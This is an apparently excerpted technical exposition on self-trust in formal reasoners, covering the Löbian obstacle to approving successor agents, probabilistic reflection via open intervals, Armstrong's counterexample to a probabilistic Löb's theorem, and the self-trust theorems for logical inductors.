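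The first agent can, however, approve a successor with a weaker proof system. Let PA be Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. Let PA₁ be PA together with "if PA proves φ, then φ" for every φ. Let PA₂ add the same assertions about PA₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in PA₃ can trust a successor that reasons in PA₂. That successor can trust one that reasons in PA₁, which can trust one that reasons in PA. Each successor can prove less than the agent that built it. For example, PA₂ proves that PA₁ is consistent, but PA₁ does not. Starting with a stronger system allows more successors but does not prevent this loss.

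So an agent that relies on proof can vouch only for successors that prove less than it does. This is the wrong way round, since a reasoner ordinarily defers to its later self because that self will know more.

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a LessWrong post, argues that the problem isn't real. Any agent that acts on its proofs already believes, outside the logic, that its logic is sound, so it doesn't need to prove soundness. A commenter replied that the same proofs seem to go through even if the agent has such a belief "in its back pocket", and asked how the belief was supposed to affect the agent's reasoning or actions. The objection seems right. The belief doesn't help unless it affects which successors the agent approves. If it does, the agent is really using a larger procedure that combines the logic and the belief. An equally capable successor will use the larger procedure too, so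 the agent must now trust that. If the agent can describe this procedure and the procedure satisfies the three facts above, Löb's theorem applies to it as well.

### Knowing one's own probabilities

Christiano also asked what would happen to an agent that was only 99% confident of its own correctness. He first describes an agent that believes itself to be perfectly calibrated. For any claim A, probability p and time T, it considers two statements:

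- At time T, I will give A probability p.
- At time T, I will give A probability p, and A is true.

The agent's probability for the second statement is exactly p times its probability for the first. Dividing one by the other shows that this condition is Reflection towards the agent itself at time T. Christiano thought, with some hesitation, that Löb's theorem rules this out because of the case p = 1. In that case, the agent would be certain that if it is certain of A at time T, then A is true. Given enough time to follow Löb's argument, it would become certain of A. He did not know whether the same would happen if the multiple only had to be within 0.01 of p. In the comments he suggested that never giving anything probability 1 might avoid the difficulty.

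In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a consistent way for a reasoner to describe its own probabilities. "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic" starts from Tarski's theorem that a language able to express arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain a sentence equivalent to "This sentence is not true", which would be a contradiction because the sentence would be true if and only if it were not true.

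The excerpt in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)'s 2013 announcement, *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, mentions two standard responses. One is to discuss the truth of a language's sentences only in a second, richer language. The other is to accept that some sentences are neither true nor false. Christiano and his co-authors find the second unsatisfying because it also leaves many harmless sentences about self-reference undefined. They propose to give such sentences probabilities instead.

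Let P(φ) be the probability the reasoner assigns to a sentence φ. P obeys the laws of probability and gives probability 1 to the axioms of some background theory. The reasoner's language contains a symbol, Pr, that is meant to stand for P, so that the reasoner can have beliefs about its own probabilities. The strictest way to make Pr match P would require the reasoner to be certain of the exact value of P(φ), so that if P(φ) = t, then P(Pr(φ) = t) = 1.

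A reasoner cannot simply assert that its own conclusions are true, because a sentence can refer to the probability the reasoner assigns it. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives the example of a sentence W that amounts to "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If P(W) is below 0.3, a reasoner that knows this is certain that W is true, so P(W) should be 1. If P(W) is 0.3 or higher, a reasoner that knows this is certain that W is false, so P(W) should be 0.

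Christiano and his co-authors therefore require slightly less. For all rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Pr(φ) < b) = 1.

The reasoner is certain that its probability for a statement lies in every open interval (one that excludes its end points) that contains it, however narrow. For example, if P(W) is 0.3, the reasoner is certain that Pr(W) lies between 0.29 and 0.31, and between 0.2999 and 0.3001. But it need not be certain that Pr(W) is exactly 0.3.

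| Actual value of P(W) | If the agent must know the exact value | If it must know only open intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | W is certain, a contradiction | W is certain, a contradiction |
| Exactly 0.3 | W is certainly false, a contradiction | No contradiction |
| Above 0.3 | W is certainly false, a contradiction | W is certainly false, a contradiction |

So P(W) must be 0.3. In Yudkowsky's description, the agent thinks there is about a 30% chance that its probability is slightly under 0.3 and a 70% chance that it is slightly over. W is true in the first case and false in the second, so 0.3 is the right probability. The agent is certain of each statement "Pr(W) is within 0.01 of 0.3", "within 0.0001 of 0.3" and so on. But it is not certain of the general statement that Pr(W) is within every positive distance of 0.3, because that would imply Pr(W) is exactly 0.3.

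Conversely, if the agent gives any positive probability to a ≤ Pr(φ) ≤ b, then P(φ) is between a and b, inclusive. Otherwise P(φ) would lie in some open interval outside that range, and the agent would be certain that Pr(φ) did too. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, one of the paper's authors said he would prefer to allow exact statements but thought the limitation modest, since programmers don't rely on exact comparisons of decimal numbers either.

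### Why such probabilities exist

W is only one sentence, but the reasoner needs suitable probabilities for all sentences at once, including sentences about one another's probabilities. The proof that such probabilities exist treats each possible P as a point with one coordinate between 0 and 1 for each sentence.

For any candidate P, list every true statement of the form a < P(φ) < b, with the symbol Pr written in place of P. Let f(P) be the set of coherent assignments that are certain of the list and of the background theory. These are the opinions one could hold while certain that P's probabilities are as listed. A reasoner that knows its own probabilities is a P that belongs to f(P).

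If P(W) is below 0.3, every assignment in f(P) gives the sentence W probability 1, and if P(W) is above 0.3, every assignment gives W probability 0. At exactly 0.3, f(P) contains assignments that give W any probability from 0 to 1, including 0.3. If the list contained exact values, f(P) at 0.3 would allow only 0, so f(P) would never contain an assignment that gives W the same probability as P does.

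The general case uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that some P lies in its own f(P) if f meets certain conditions. The coherent assignments form a closed, bounded region, and any mixture of two of them is also coherent. Each f(P) is non-empty, since one can always interpret Pr as P. It also contains every mixture of its members, because if two assignments give probability 1 to everything on the list, so does any mixture of them.

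The last condition is that if a sequence of candidates approaches P, and assignments chosen from each candidate's f approach a limit, that limit must belong to f(P). Open intervals guarantee this. If P(φ) is strictly between a and b, then the candidates' probabilities for φ eventually are too, so the chosen assignments are eventually certain that Pr(φ) is strictly between a and b, and so is their limit. This argument fails for closed intervals. P(φ) might equal b while every candidate's probability was slightly above b, and then none of the chosen assignments would have to be certain that Pr(φ) is at most b.

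### What self-knowledge leaves out

The proof shows that a suitable P exists but gives no way to compute it. If the background theory includes ordinary arithmetic, no algorithm could compute one to any desired precision. With such an algorithm, one could go through all sentences in order, adding each sentence or its negation to a list while keeping the probability that the whole list is true above zero. At least one of the two options always has positive probability, and a precise enough calculation would find it. The result would be a computable, consistent theory that extended arithmetic and settled every sentence. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, as strengthened by Rosser, rules out such a theory.

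*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) examines this conflict between a rich language and accessible probabilities. A framework by Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic. Defining those probabilities in arithmetic would therefore also define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem shows is impossible. The paper replaces truth with provability. The probabilities can then be defined in arithmetic, but they still can't be computed.

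The reasoner also cannot be certain of the general principle, even though it satisfies it. Christiano and his co-authors show that a contradiction would follow if P gave probability 1 to the statement that it meets the open-interval condition for every sentence. Cieśliński and colleagues similarly show that their basic system becomes inconsistent if they add the principle "if I am certain of φ, then I am certain that I am certain of φ" as an axiom. Their proof leaves open whether the principle can be true of a reasoner that cannot assert it, because the proof uses the rule that whatever the system proves has probability 1, and this rule applies to the principle only if it is an axiom.

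More importantly for deference, knowing one's probabilities is different from regarding them as accurate. The existence proof works for any consistent background theory, including theories that make false claims. One example is PA plus the statement "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, this theory is too, because PA cannot refute the added statement. There is therefore a P that knows its own probabilities to any precision but is certain of the false claim that PA is inconsistent.

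Self-supporting sentences show the same thing on a smaller scale. Let H be equivalent to "My probability for H is at least 0.5." The open-interval condition permits P(H) to be 0, 0.5 or 1, and gives no reason to prefer any of them. By contrast, a sentence equivalent to "I prove this sentence" automatically satisfies the assumption of Löb's theorem, so the system proves it. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* grew out of an attempt to find a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem that would settle cases like H.

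### Löb's theorem for probabilities

Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for reasoners who use probabilities. In the simplest probabilistic version, "I prove φ" becomes "my probability for φ is at least 0.99". The theorem would then imply that any reasoner certain of

if Pr(φ) ≥ 0.99, then φ

must also be certain of φ.

Armstrong first looked at where the original proof fails. The proof's third fact was that if the system proves a statement, it also proves that the statement is provable. A reasoner that knows its probabilities only up to open intervals has no exact counterpart to this. If its probability for φ is at least 0.99, it can be certain that this probability is at least 0.98999, but not always that it is at least 0.99. The difference can be as small as one likes, but the final steps of Löb's argument work only if it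 is zero.

A theorem can be true even if one proof of it fails, so Armstrong gave a counterexample. Let φ be 0 = 1. The reasoner can be certain that its probability for 0 = 1 is below 0.01. It is then certain that the conditional "if Pr(0 = 1) ≥ 0.99, then 0 = 1" is true, because the "if" part is false, but it does not believe that 0 = 1.

The counterexample works because a consistent system cannot prove that it will never prove 0 = 1, but a reasoner can be certain that it gives 0 = 1 a low probability. The obstacle that stopped an agent from approving its equal therefore no longer applies in the same form. Armstrong concluded that two identical reasoners of this sort could trust each other to within an arbitrarily small margin. But Demski and colleagues note that he did not prove that any agent would leave its successors' properties unchanged, and they try to prove this for agents that maximise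 expected utility.

There is also a limit to how far such a reasoner can trust even its present probabilities. Let V be equivalent to "My probability for V is less than 0.99." By the argument used for W, P(V) is 0.99, and the reasoner gives probability 0.01 to the possibility that Pr(V) is 0.99 or more. On that supposition V is false, so

P(V | Pr(V) ≥ 0.99) = 0.

Total Trust would require this to be at least 0.99. The reasoner is unsure of its own probability only within a range narrower than any positive number, but the sharp threshold at 0.99 falls inside that range. The same kind of sentence arises for logical inductors, which do compute probabilities for claims about themselves. Garrabrant and colleagues state self-trust for logical inductors with a threshold that rises gradually.

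## What does a logical inductor believe about its own future estimates?

Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices at which it must trade. They require only that nobody with limited computing power can make unlimited money from those prices while risking a limited amount. The reasoner's trust in its own later estimates follows from this requirement. In 2013 Christiano and his co-authors showed that a reasoner could know its own probabilities almost exactly, but no algorithm could compute those probabilities. A logical inductor's prices on any given day are computable.

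### Sentences as shares

On each day n, the inductor gives every sentence φ of a formal language a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1. A share in φ pays 1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false, and the inductor must buy or sell shares at that price. A price of 0.75 therefore works as a probability of 75%.

A deductive process slowly outputs proven sentences. In the standard example, by day n it has output every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The inductor should assign sensible probabilities to sentences long before their proofs appear.

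Traders bet against the inductor. For each day, a trader supplies a strategy, a rule for how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell, given all prices through that day. A trader is efficient if it can write out its strategy for day n in time that grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n³. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) notes that this particular limit is not crucial to the definition.

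Suppose the inductor prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.5 every day, and a trader buys one share each day. If the proof appears on day 20, the trader can lose at most 9.5 before then, on its first 19 shares. From day 20 on, every share is certain to pay 1, so the trader exploits the market by making a profit of 0.5 on each share, and its total profit grows forever.

Some sentences can be neither proved nor disproved, so their shares never pay out. To value these shares, Garrabrant and colleagues consider every plausible world. A world plausible on day n is any assignment of "true" and "false" to all sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes every sentence published by then true. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken over all days and all the worlds plausible on each day, is bounded below but not above.

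Under this definition, a trader can also profit by spotting that two prices are inconsistent. Suppose "φ or ψ" has a proof but neither φ nor ψ does. Ten shares of φ at 0.2 and ten of ψ at 0.3 cost 5 in total. Once the deductive process publishes "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least 10 in every plausible world.

A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader exploits. This condition, the logical induction criterion, weakens the old requirement that an agent never accept bets it is certain to lose. A logical inductor can accept such bets, but no efficient trader can keep finding them and profit without limit.

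As a result, the price of each sentence converges. If the price of φ fell below 0.4 and rose above 0.6 infinitely often, a trader could buy below 0.4, sell above 0.6 and gain at least 0.2 each time. The trader must also limit its risk. If it bought 10 shares before the first sale, 100 before the next and then 1,000, its possible losses would have no limit, so it wouldn't count as exploiting the market. The trader in Garrabrant and colleagues' proof avoids this by never owning more than one share. A similar trade prevents the inductor from expecting its estimates to move in a known direction.

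### Why strategies must be continuous

A trader's strategy must be continuous, which means that a small enough change in prices changes its orders only slightly. Without this rule there might be no logical inductors. For example, a sentence that amounts to "My price today is below 0.5" is true when its price is below 0.5 and false otherwise. A trader that could switch abruptly from buying it below 0.5 to selling it at 0.5 or above would make money at every price.

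A continuous trader can't do this, because if it buys at one price and sells at another, it must do neither at some price in between. For example, a trader that orders 10 × (0.5 − price) shares buys one share at 0.4, sells one at 0.6 and does nothing at 0.5. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the continuity rule as a limit on precision, since each trader sees the prices but cannot react to arbitrarily small differences in them.

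Their algorithm for computing a logical inductor depends on this property. On each day n, it combines a growing list of efficient traders into one large trader, keeping each within a budget. It then searches for prices at which the large trader's orders gain at most 2⁻ⁿ in any world. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist because the orders vary continuously with the prices. The large trader's total gain therefore stays below 1. If any efficient trader could exploit these prices, the large trader would exploit them too, so no efficient trader can.

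### Estimates built from prices

An estimate of a quantity also has to come from the prices of sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues work with quantities that the underlying theory proves to have exactly one value, between 0 and 1. An example is the proportion of sevens in a certain block of 1,000 digits of π. On day n, the inductor's estimate of such a quantity X is

Eₙ[X] = (1/n) × [Pₙ(X > 0) + Pₙ(X > 1/n) + … + Pₙ(X > (n − 1)/n)].

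On day 5, for example, the prices of "X > 0", "X > 0.2", "X > 0.4", "X > 0.6" and "X > 0.8" might be 1, 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The estimate is 2.6/5 = 0.52. The average of a quantity X between 0 and 1 equals the area under the curve of the probability that X exceeds x, and the sum approximates this area. The approximation becomes finer as n grows.

The formula above always gives a number between 0 and 1. Multiplying each possible value of X by its price and adding up the results could give a number above 1, because the inductor may not yet have learned that X has only one value. For example, if it priced both "X is between 0.6 and 0.8" and "X is between 0.8 and 1" at 1, then even using the lower end of each range would give an estimate of 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. When X is the truth value of a sentence, the formula's estimate approaches the sentence's price.

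### Expecting no net change

The theorems about self-trust concern sequences of questions, one for each day. For example, let Xₙ be the proportion of sevens in a block of 1,000 digits of π whose position grows very fast with n. A program must be able to write out the question Xₙ in polynomial time, but answering it may take any amount of time. If no efficient method can pick out digits that are more likely than others to be sevens, the inductor's estimate of Xₙ on day n approaches 0.1. The inductor learns to treat the digits as random, as the agent counting sevens did.

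A deferral function f picks a later day f(n) for each day n. It must be computable in time polynomial in f(n), which allows very distant days, such as day 2ⁿ. Let Fₙ be the inductor's expectation operator on day f(n), so that Fₙ(Xₙ) is its later estimate of the answer to today's question, Xₙ. Today the inductor is uncertain what that later estimate will be, but it has an estimate of it. The sign ≈ means the difference between the two sides tends to zero as n grows.

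The first theorem, Expected Future Expectations, is

Eₙ[Xₙ] ≈ Eₙ[Fₙ(Xₙ)].

This is the averaging condition with an error that vanishes over time. A logical inductor can't go on forever estimating 0.1 today while expecting to estimate 0.2 later. No Expected Net Update is the same result for the price of a sentence:

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ[Fₙ(φₙ)],

where Fₙ(φₙ) is the price of φₙ on day f(n). If the inductor can tell what its later price will be, it learns to set that price today.

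The proof has three steps.

1. On day f(n), the inductor knows its own estimates. Its estimate of Xₙ and its estimate of "my estimate of Xₙ today" are nearly equal.
2. On day n, the inductor might not be able to work out which day f(n) is, so its beliefs are about "the day that program f outputs for n". The theory proves that this is the same day, so the inductor's estimates under the two descriptions also nearly agree.
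3. Since the inductor will regard Xₙ and Fₙ(Xₙ) as nearly equal on day f(n), it must already do so on day n.

The first two steps use provability induction. Suppose an efficient program can write out a sequence of sentences, each of which the theory proves. Then the inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n approaches 1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of them. The result extends to linear relations between quantities, such as equality. The inductor's own estimate is the output of a computation, so the theory can prove what it is. If the inductor kept misjudging its own prices, a trader who could see those prices would profit.

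The third step uses Preemptive Learning to carry beliefs back from later days to earlier ones. On day f(n), the inductor values the difference Xₙ − Fₙ(Xₙ) at about zero. If it valued the difference at −0.1 on infinitely many days n, a trader could, roughly speaking, buy at that price and sell later at zero. Turning this into a continuous strategy with limited risk takes more work, but the same idea explains why prices converge.

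The Bayesian derivation of the averaging condition assumes that the agent can list what it might learn and is certain that it will condition on what it does learn. This proof assumes neither. The inductor's beliefs can change simply because it has thought for longer.

### From weights to Self-Trust

The averaging condition is too weak to justify deference, since the detective's assistant satisfied it while changing his estimates in the wrong direction. The third theorem, No Expected Net Update under Conditionals, closes this gap by adding a weight w between 0 and 1:

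Eₙ[Xₙ × w] ≈ Eₙ[Fₙ(Xₙ) × w].

The weight can depend on any prices up to day f(n), as long as it varies continuously with them and a program can efficiently write out the rule for it. So the inductor may be as uncertain today about the weight as it is about its later estimate.

The assistant fails this stronger test. If the weight is 1 when the assistant's estimate is 0.2 and 0 when it is 0.7, the detective expects the weighted truth value to be 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 but the assistant's weighted estimate to be 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. Van Fraassen derived Reflection from a bet that is either on or off, and the weight generalizes that bet because it can also take values in between.

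The proof adds one step to the previous one. On day f(n) the weight is a known number, so the inductor can multiply its two nearly equal estimates by it. The products are also nearly equal, and by Preemptive Learning the same result holds on day n.

Self-Trust follows from a particular choice of weight. A soft threshold at p with width δ is

- 0 if the later price is p or less
- (price − p)/δ if the later price is between p and p + δ
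- 1 if the later price is above p + δ.

Let S be the soft threshold applied to Fₙ(φₙ), the price of φₙ on day f(n). Self-Trust is then

Eₙ[φₙ × S] ≳ p × Eₙ[S],

where φₙ stands for its truth value, and ≳ means that the left side can fall below the right only by an amount that tends to zero.

Using S as the weight in the third theorem gives Eₙ[φₙ × S] ≈ Eₙ[Fₙ(φₙ) × S]. When the later price is p or less, S is zero, so Fₙ(φₙ) × S and p × S are both zero. When the later price is above p, Fₙ(φₙ) × S is the larger of the two. So Fₙ(φₙ) × S is never below p × S, and the theory can prove this. By provability induction, the inductor's estimates come to satisfy the same inequality, which gives Self-Trust. The appendix's proof uses the same steps for this particular weight.

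The table shows an example with p = 0.7 and δ = 0.1.

| Price on day f(n) | Probability today | S | Probability × S | Probability × S × price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.1125 |
| 0.90 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.1800 |
| Total | | | 0.35 | 0.2925 |

By the weighted theorem, Eₙ[φₙ × S] is about 0.2925, which is more than 0.7 × 0.35 = 0.245. Dividing 0.2925 by 0.35 gives about 0.84. This is roughly the inductor's probability for φₙ given that φₙ's later price will be above 0.7, compared with today's price of 0.705.

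Self-Trust also describes a bet. Suppose the later self will buy S shares of φₙ at price p, where S is 0 if its own price for φₙ is p or less and 1 if its own price is clearly higher. The profit is (φₙ − p) × S, and moving everything in Self-Trust to one side gives Eₙ[(φₙ − p) × S] ≳ 0. Today's inductor therefore expects at most a vanishing loss from letting its later self make the purchase.

### Sentences about the inductor's own price

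The derivation seems to need a gradual threshold only when the sentence φₙ is itself about the later price. The simplest case is a sentence about its own price today. For a fixed number p, let χₙ be a sentence that is true exactly when the inductor prices it below p on day n. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of χₙ on day n converges to p.

Suppose instead that p is 0.8 and the price is below 0.75 on infinitely many days. The sentence is true on those days, so a trader who buys a share on each of them gains at least 0.25 each time. If the price is above 0.85 on infinitely many days, the sentence is false on those days, and a trader profits by selling. Either trader would exploit the market, so the price must approach 0.8. It ends up so close that no efficient trader can tell which side of 0.8 it is on. This makes 0.8 a fair price for the same reason that 0.3 was the right probability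 for W.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a human case. A friend with a very precise brain scanner asks how likely you think it is that, at 10am tomorrow, you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. As 10am approaches, growing confidence in the claim makes it false, and growing doubt makes it true. This pushes your probability so close to 80% that you can't predict the scanner's reading.

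Now let φₙ be the sentence "My price on day f(n) will be below 0.5." On day f(n), this sentence is about its own current price, so that price will be very close to 0.5. No Expected Net Update then implies that today's price is close to 0.5 too.

With a sharp threshold, Self-Trust would be false for this sentence. If the later price is 0.5 or more, φₙ is false, so the theory can refute the combined claim "φₙ is true and its later price is at least 0.5", and the inductor's price for that claim approaches zero. But "the later price is at least 0.5" is the negation of φₙ, and the inductor prices it at about 0.5. A sharp version of Self-Trust would therefore require the combined claim's price to be at least about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

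The inductor is right to violate the sharp version. Given that its later price is exactly 0.5, φₙ is certainly false, so its answer should be close to 0. Given only that the later price is extremely close to 0.5, it learns nothing, because it already expected this, so its answer should be about 0.5. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that an inductor can trust its future self in general and still think it can do better when that future self faces a paradox.

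The soft threshold removes the conflict. With p = 0.5 and a width of 0.01, a later price of 0.50001 makes S only 0.001. Both sides of Self-Trust are then close to zero, so the theorem holds but constrains very little. With p = 0.48 and the same width, S is 1 for any later price above 0.49. The inductor expects its later price to be in that range, and its price of about 0.5 easily satisfies the theorem.

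The sharp case does not return even if the width shrinks quickly as n grows. Whenever S is positive, the later price is above 0.5 and φₙ is false, so Eₙ[φₙ × S] is about zero. Self-Trust then implies that Eₙ[S] is also about zero. So for any efficiently computable width, the inductor expects its later price not to exceed 0.5 by a noticeable fraction of that width.

### Compared with Total Trust

Self-Trust and Total Trust have the same basic form. Both concern what the agent should expect if the estimate it trusts is above some threshold, and both allow it to expect a value above that threshold.

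| | Total Trust | Self-Trust |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Every quantity | Truth values of sentences in an efficiently computable sequence |
| Thresholds | Any number, applied sharply | Rational numbers that may depend continuously on prices, applied softly |
| How the condition enters | As a supposition, which requires dividing by its probability | As a weight, with no division |
| When it holds | For the agent's actual beliefs at one time | In the limit, as n grows |

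The weighted theorem applies to any quantity between 0 and 1, not only to the truth of sentences, so the same derivation gives a version of Self-Trust for the proportion of sevens. Applying Self-Trust to the negation of φₙ shows that today's inductor must not expect φₙ to be true more than a fraction p of the time when the later price is below p.

The weighted theorem is stronger than Total Trust in one respect, because its weight can select a narrow band of later estimates instead of everything above a threshold. This gives a soft version of Reflection. Suppose w rises from 0 at an estimate of 0.74 to 1 at 0.745, stays there until 0.755 and falls back to 0 at 0.76. Then Eₙ[Xₙ × w] must lie between 0.74 × Eₙ[w] and 0.76 × Eₙ[w], apart from a vanishing error.

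Alice, the slightly overconfident forecaster who still earned local trust, shows the difference. A weight on the band around her 75% forecasts would expose her error, giving 1/3 × 0.70 = 0.233 for the rain and 1/3 × 0.75 = 0.25 for her forecast. A logical inductor cannot keep expecting its later self to have a record like Alice's over an endless sequence of questions.

Modest experts rule out Reflection because they are unsure of their own estimates. A logical inductor is also unsure of its estimates, but becomes less so over time. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if today's price of φₙ lies between two bounds by some margin, the inductor becomes nearly certain that the price is between them, and that the required margin can shrink towards zero. Its remaining doubt concerns differences too small to noticeably change a continuous weight.

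### Does it expect to become more accurate?

Garrabrant and colleagues describe self-trust informally as a reasoner's expectation that its future beliefs about a hard problem will be more accurate than its present ones. The theorem called Self-Trust does not mention accuracy, but the weighted theorem implies the expected improvement for squared error. Let c be today's estimate of Xₙ, and write F for Fₙ(Xₙ). Squared error splits into two parts, as it did for an agent and an expert, provided that the inductor's estimate of the cross term (Xₙ − F)(F − c) is about zero. Using F itself as the weight shows that Eₙ[(Xₙ − F) × F] is about zero, and a constant weight shows the same for Eₙ[(Xₙ − F) × c]. So

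Eₙ[(Xₙ − c)²] ≈ Eₙ[(Xₙ − F)²] + Eₙ[(F − c)²].

The inductor expects its later estimate to have a lower squared error than today's, by an amount equal to the variance it expects in that later estimate. The agent counting sevens expected a squared error of 90 today and 36 tomorrow, and the difference of 54 is the variance of tomorrow's estimate. If the inductor expects its estimate not to change, it expects no improvement.

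The results above describe what the inductor believes about its later self. Garrabrant and colleagues also give partial answers to the separate question of whether the later self deserves this trust. If the theory can eventually prove or refute every sentence in a sequence, the average difference between the inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n and that sentence's truth value comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often. The same holds for any infinite selection of these sentences that a continuous, efficient rule can make from the prices. If each answer in the selection becomes available before the inductor has to price the next selected sentence, the average difference converges to zero.

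Without such feedback, a good reasoner can have a terrible record for long periods. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence in which the first sentence is about whether one distant digit of π is even, the next ten are about a second digit, the next hundred about a third, and so on. If the digits are unpredictable, 0.5 is the right probability for each sentence. But when a single digit determines whether the next billion sentences are all true or all false, a record of 50% predictions looks badly calibrated. A track record can therefore be misleading evidence about a future self if its entries are closely connected.

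### What the theorems do not guarantee

None of the results applies to any particular day. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if one changes its prices in any way on finitely many days. For example, one could set every price to 0 on day 23. Anyone who consulted the inductor that day would learn nothing, and its estimates would have no sensible relation to its later ones. The criterion permits this because a trader can make only a limited profit from finitely many bad days.

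The theorems guarantee that for any margin of error there is a day after which the error stays within it, but they give no way to find that day. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a closely related problem has no general solution. Suppose a program could tell, for each provable sentence and each margin, a day after which the sentence's price stays within that margin of 1. One could then find out whether any sentence has a proof by running two searches at once:

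- Look for a proof of the sentence.
- Look for a margin, and a day later than the program's answer for it, on which the price is further than that margin from 1.

No program can compute, for every provable sentence, when a logical inductor's price for it will be within a given distance of 1. If one existed, we could use it to decide whether any sentence is provable, by searching both for a proof and for a price lower than the program's answer allows. If the sentence is provable, the search for a proof succeeds. If it isn't, its price converges to something below 1, so the search for a low price succeeds. But no program can decide in general whether a sentence has a proof. This result concerns prices of provable sentences, not the error in Self-Trust, but it shows why one shouldn't expect a general way to compute when an inductor becomes reliable.

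The guarantees also cover only sequences of questions that a program can generate efficiently. Suppose someone with much more computing power looks through the inductor's prices each day and picks the sentence whose price differs most from the price the inductor expects it to have later. If no efficient program could produce the same sequence, the theorems don't rule out a large error on every question in it.

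Reading Self-Trust as a claim about conditional probability raises a further difficulty. Garrabrant and colleagues summarise it, "very roughly", as the claim that the inductor's probability for φ, given that its later probability will be above p, is at least p. Deriving this from the theorem requires dividing by Eₙ[S], the weight of the condition, and this division magnifies the theorem's error. The table assumes an error of 0.001 in the theorem and a p of 0.95.

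| Weight of the condition, Eₙ[S] | Error after dividing | Lowest conditional probability allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.948 |
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.002 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

If the weight of the condition stays above some fixed positive number as n grows, the error after dividing by it still tends to zero, and the conditional reading is correct in the limit. If the weight tends to zero, the error may shrink more slowly than the weight, and the theorem then implies nothing about the conditional probability.

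Garrabrant and colleagues write that if one asks a logical inductor for the probability of φ, given that it will later consider φ more than 95% likely, the answer will be at least 0.95 even if it now thinks φ unlikely. This holds in the limit for a sequence of sentences that the inductor keeps pricing at 0.1 while giving a steady 5% weight to being convinced later. By No Expected Net Update, however, an inductor that prices φₙ at 0.01 can give a weight of at most about 0.01/0.95, or 0.0105, to its price later exceeding 0.95. If the sentences' prices fall towards zero, which is where trusting its later self would matter most, this weight must also fall towards zero. The self-trust theorem then does not settle what the inductor would believe if it learned that it was going to change its mind.

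## Can a bounded reasoner trust a different and more capable one?

A logical inductor trusts its later estimates partly because traders can sell shares back to it. Suppose it prices a sentence at 0.1 today and will price it at 0.2 next month. A trader who buys now and sells then gains 0.1 per share, even if nobody ever proves or refutes the sentence. Suppose instead that the inductor will keep its price at 0.1, but a different forecaster with more computing power will announce 0.2. Nobody has to buy shares at the forecaster's figure, so the trader must hold its shares until the sentence is proved or refuted. The trader will profit in the long run only if more than 10% of such sentences are true.

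The proof of self-trust also relies on the more basic fact that, on the later day, F(X) is the inductor's own estimate of X, so the two must agree. If F belongs to an outsider, the inductor may know F(X) exactly and still disagree with it. The rest of the proof carries over. An inductor can estimate an outsider's output, as it can any program's, and if it is going to agree with the outsider later, the possibility of resale pushes it to agree now. But it needs some reason to agree later, and the outsider's record of being right can't provide one for sentences that nobody can prove or refute.

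### Forecasts that arrive in time

Suppose that on each day n an outsider announces a probability pₙ for a sentence φₙ. Each sentence is provable or refutable, but settling it may take a very long time. Suppose also that an efficient program computes the forecasts, so that the inductor could have them by day n. (The program may use the inductor's prices, as long as its forecasts vary continuously with them.) Let vᵢ be 1 if φᵢ is true and 0 if it is false. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the inductor's price for φₙ on day n approaches pₙ if

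Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − vᵢ) / Σ wᵢ → 0, for every admissible weighting w.

A weighting is a test of the forecasts. It selects some days, wholly or partly, and compares the average forecast on those days with the average truth. An admissible weighting meets three conditions:

- Its weights lie between 0 and 1, and their sum grows without limit, so the test never stops.
- An efficient program can write out the rule for the weights, which may depend on the inductor's prices but only continuously.
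- The total weight between day n and day f(n) never exceeds some constant. The deferral function f is the same for every test.

Garrabrant and his co-authors call a weighting "patient" if it meets the last condition. They need this condition because of sequences like the one in which a single digit of π settles a billion sentences, so that sensible forecasts of 0.5 have a terrible record. If f(n) comes after all the sentences that one digit settles, a patient weighting gives them only a limited total weight, however many there are.

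A trader enforces the result. Suppose the price stays at least 0.1 below the forecast on infinitely many days. The trader buys on those days, never holding more than a few unsettled shares at once. Its total gain is

Σ wᵢ(vᵢ − priceᵢ) = Σ wᵢ(vᵢ − pᵢ) + Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − priceᵢ),

where wᵢ is the number of shares it buys on day i. The last sum grows by at least 0.1 per share. The sum before it becomes negligible compared with the number of shares, because the trader's purchases are themselves an admissible test. So the trader's profit grows without limit and its losses do not, which cannot happen to a logical inductor.

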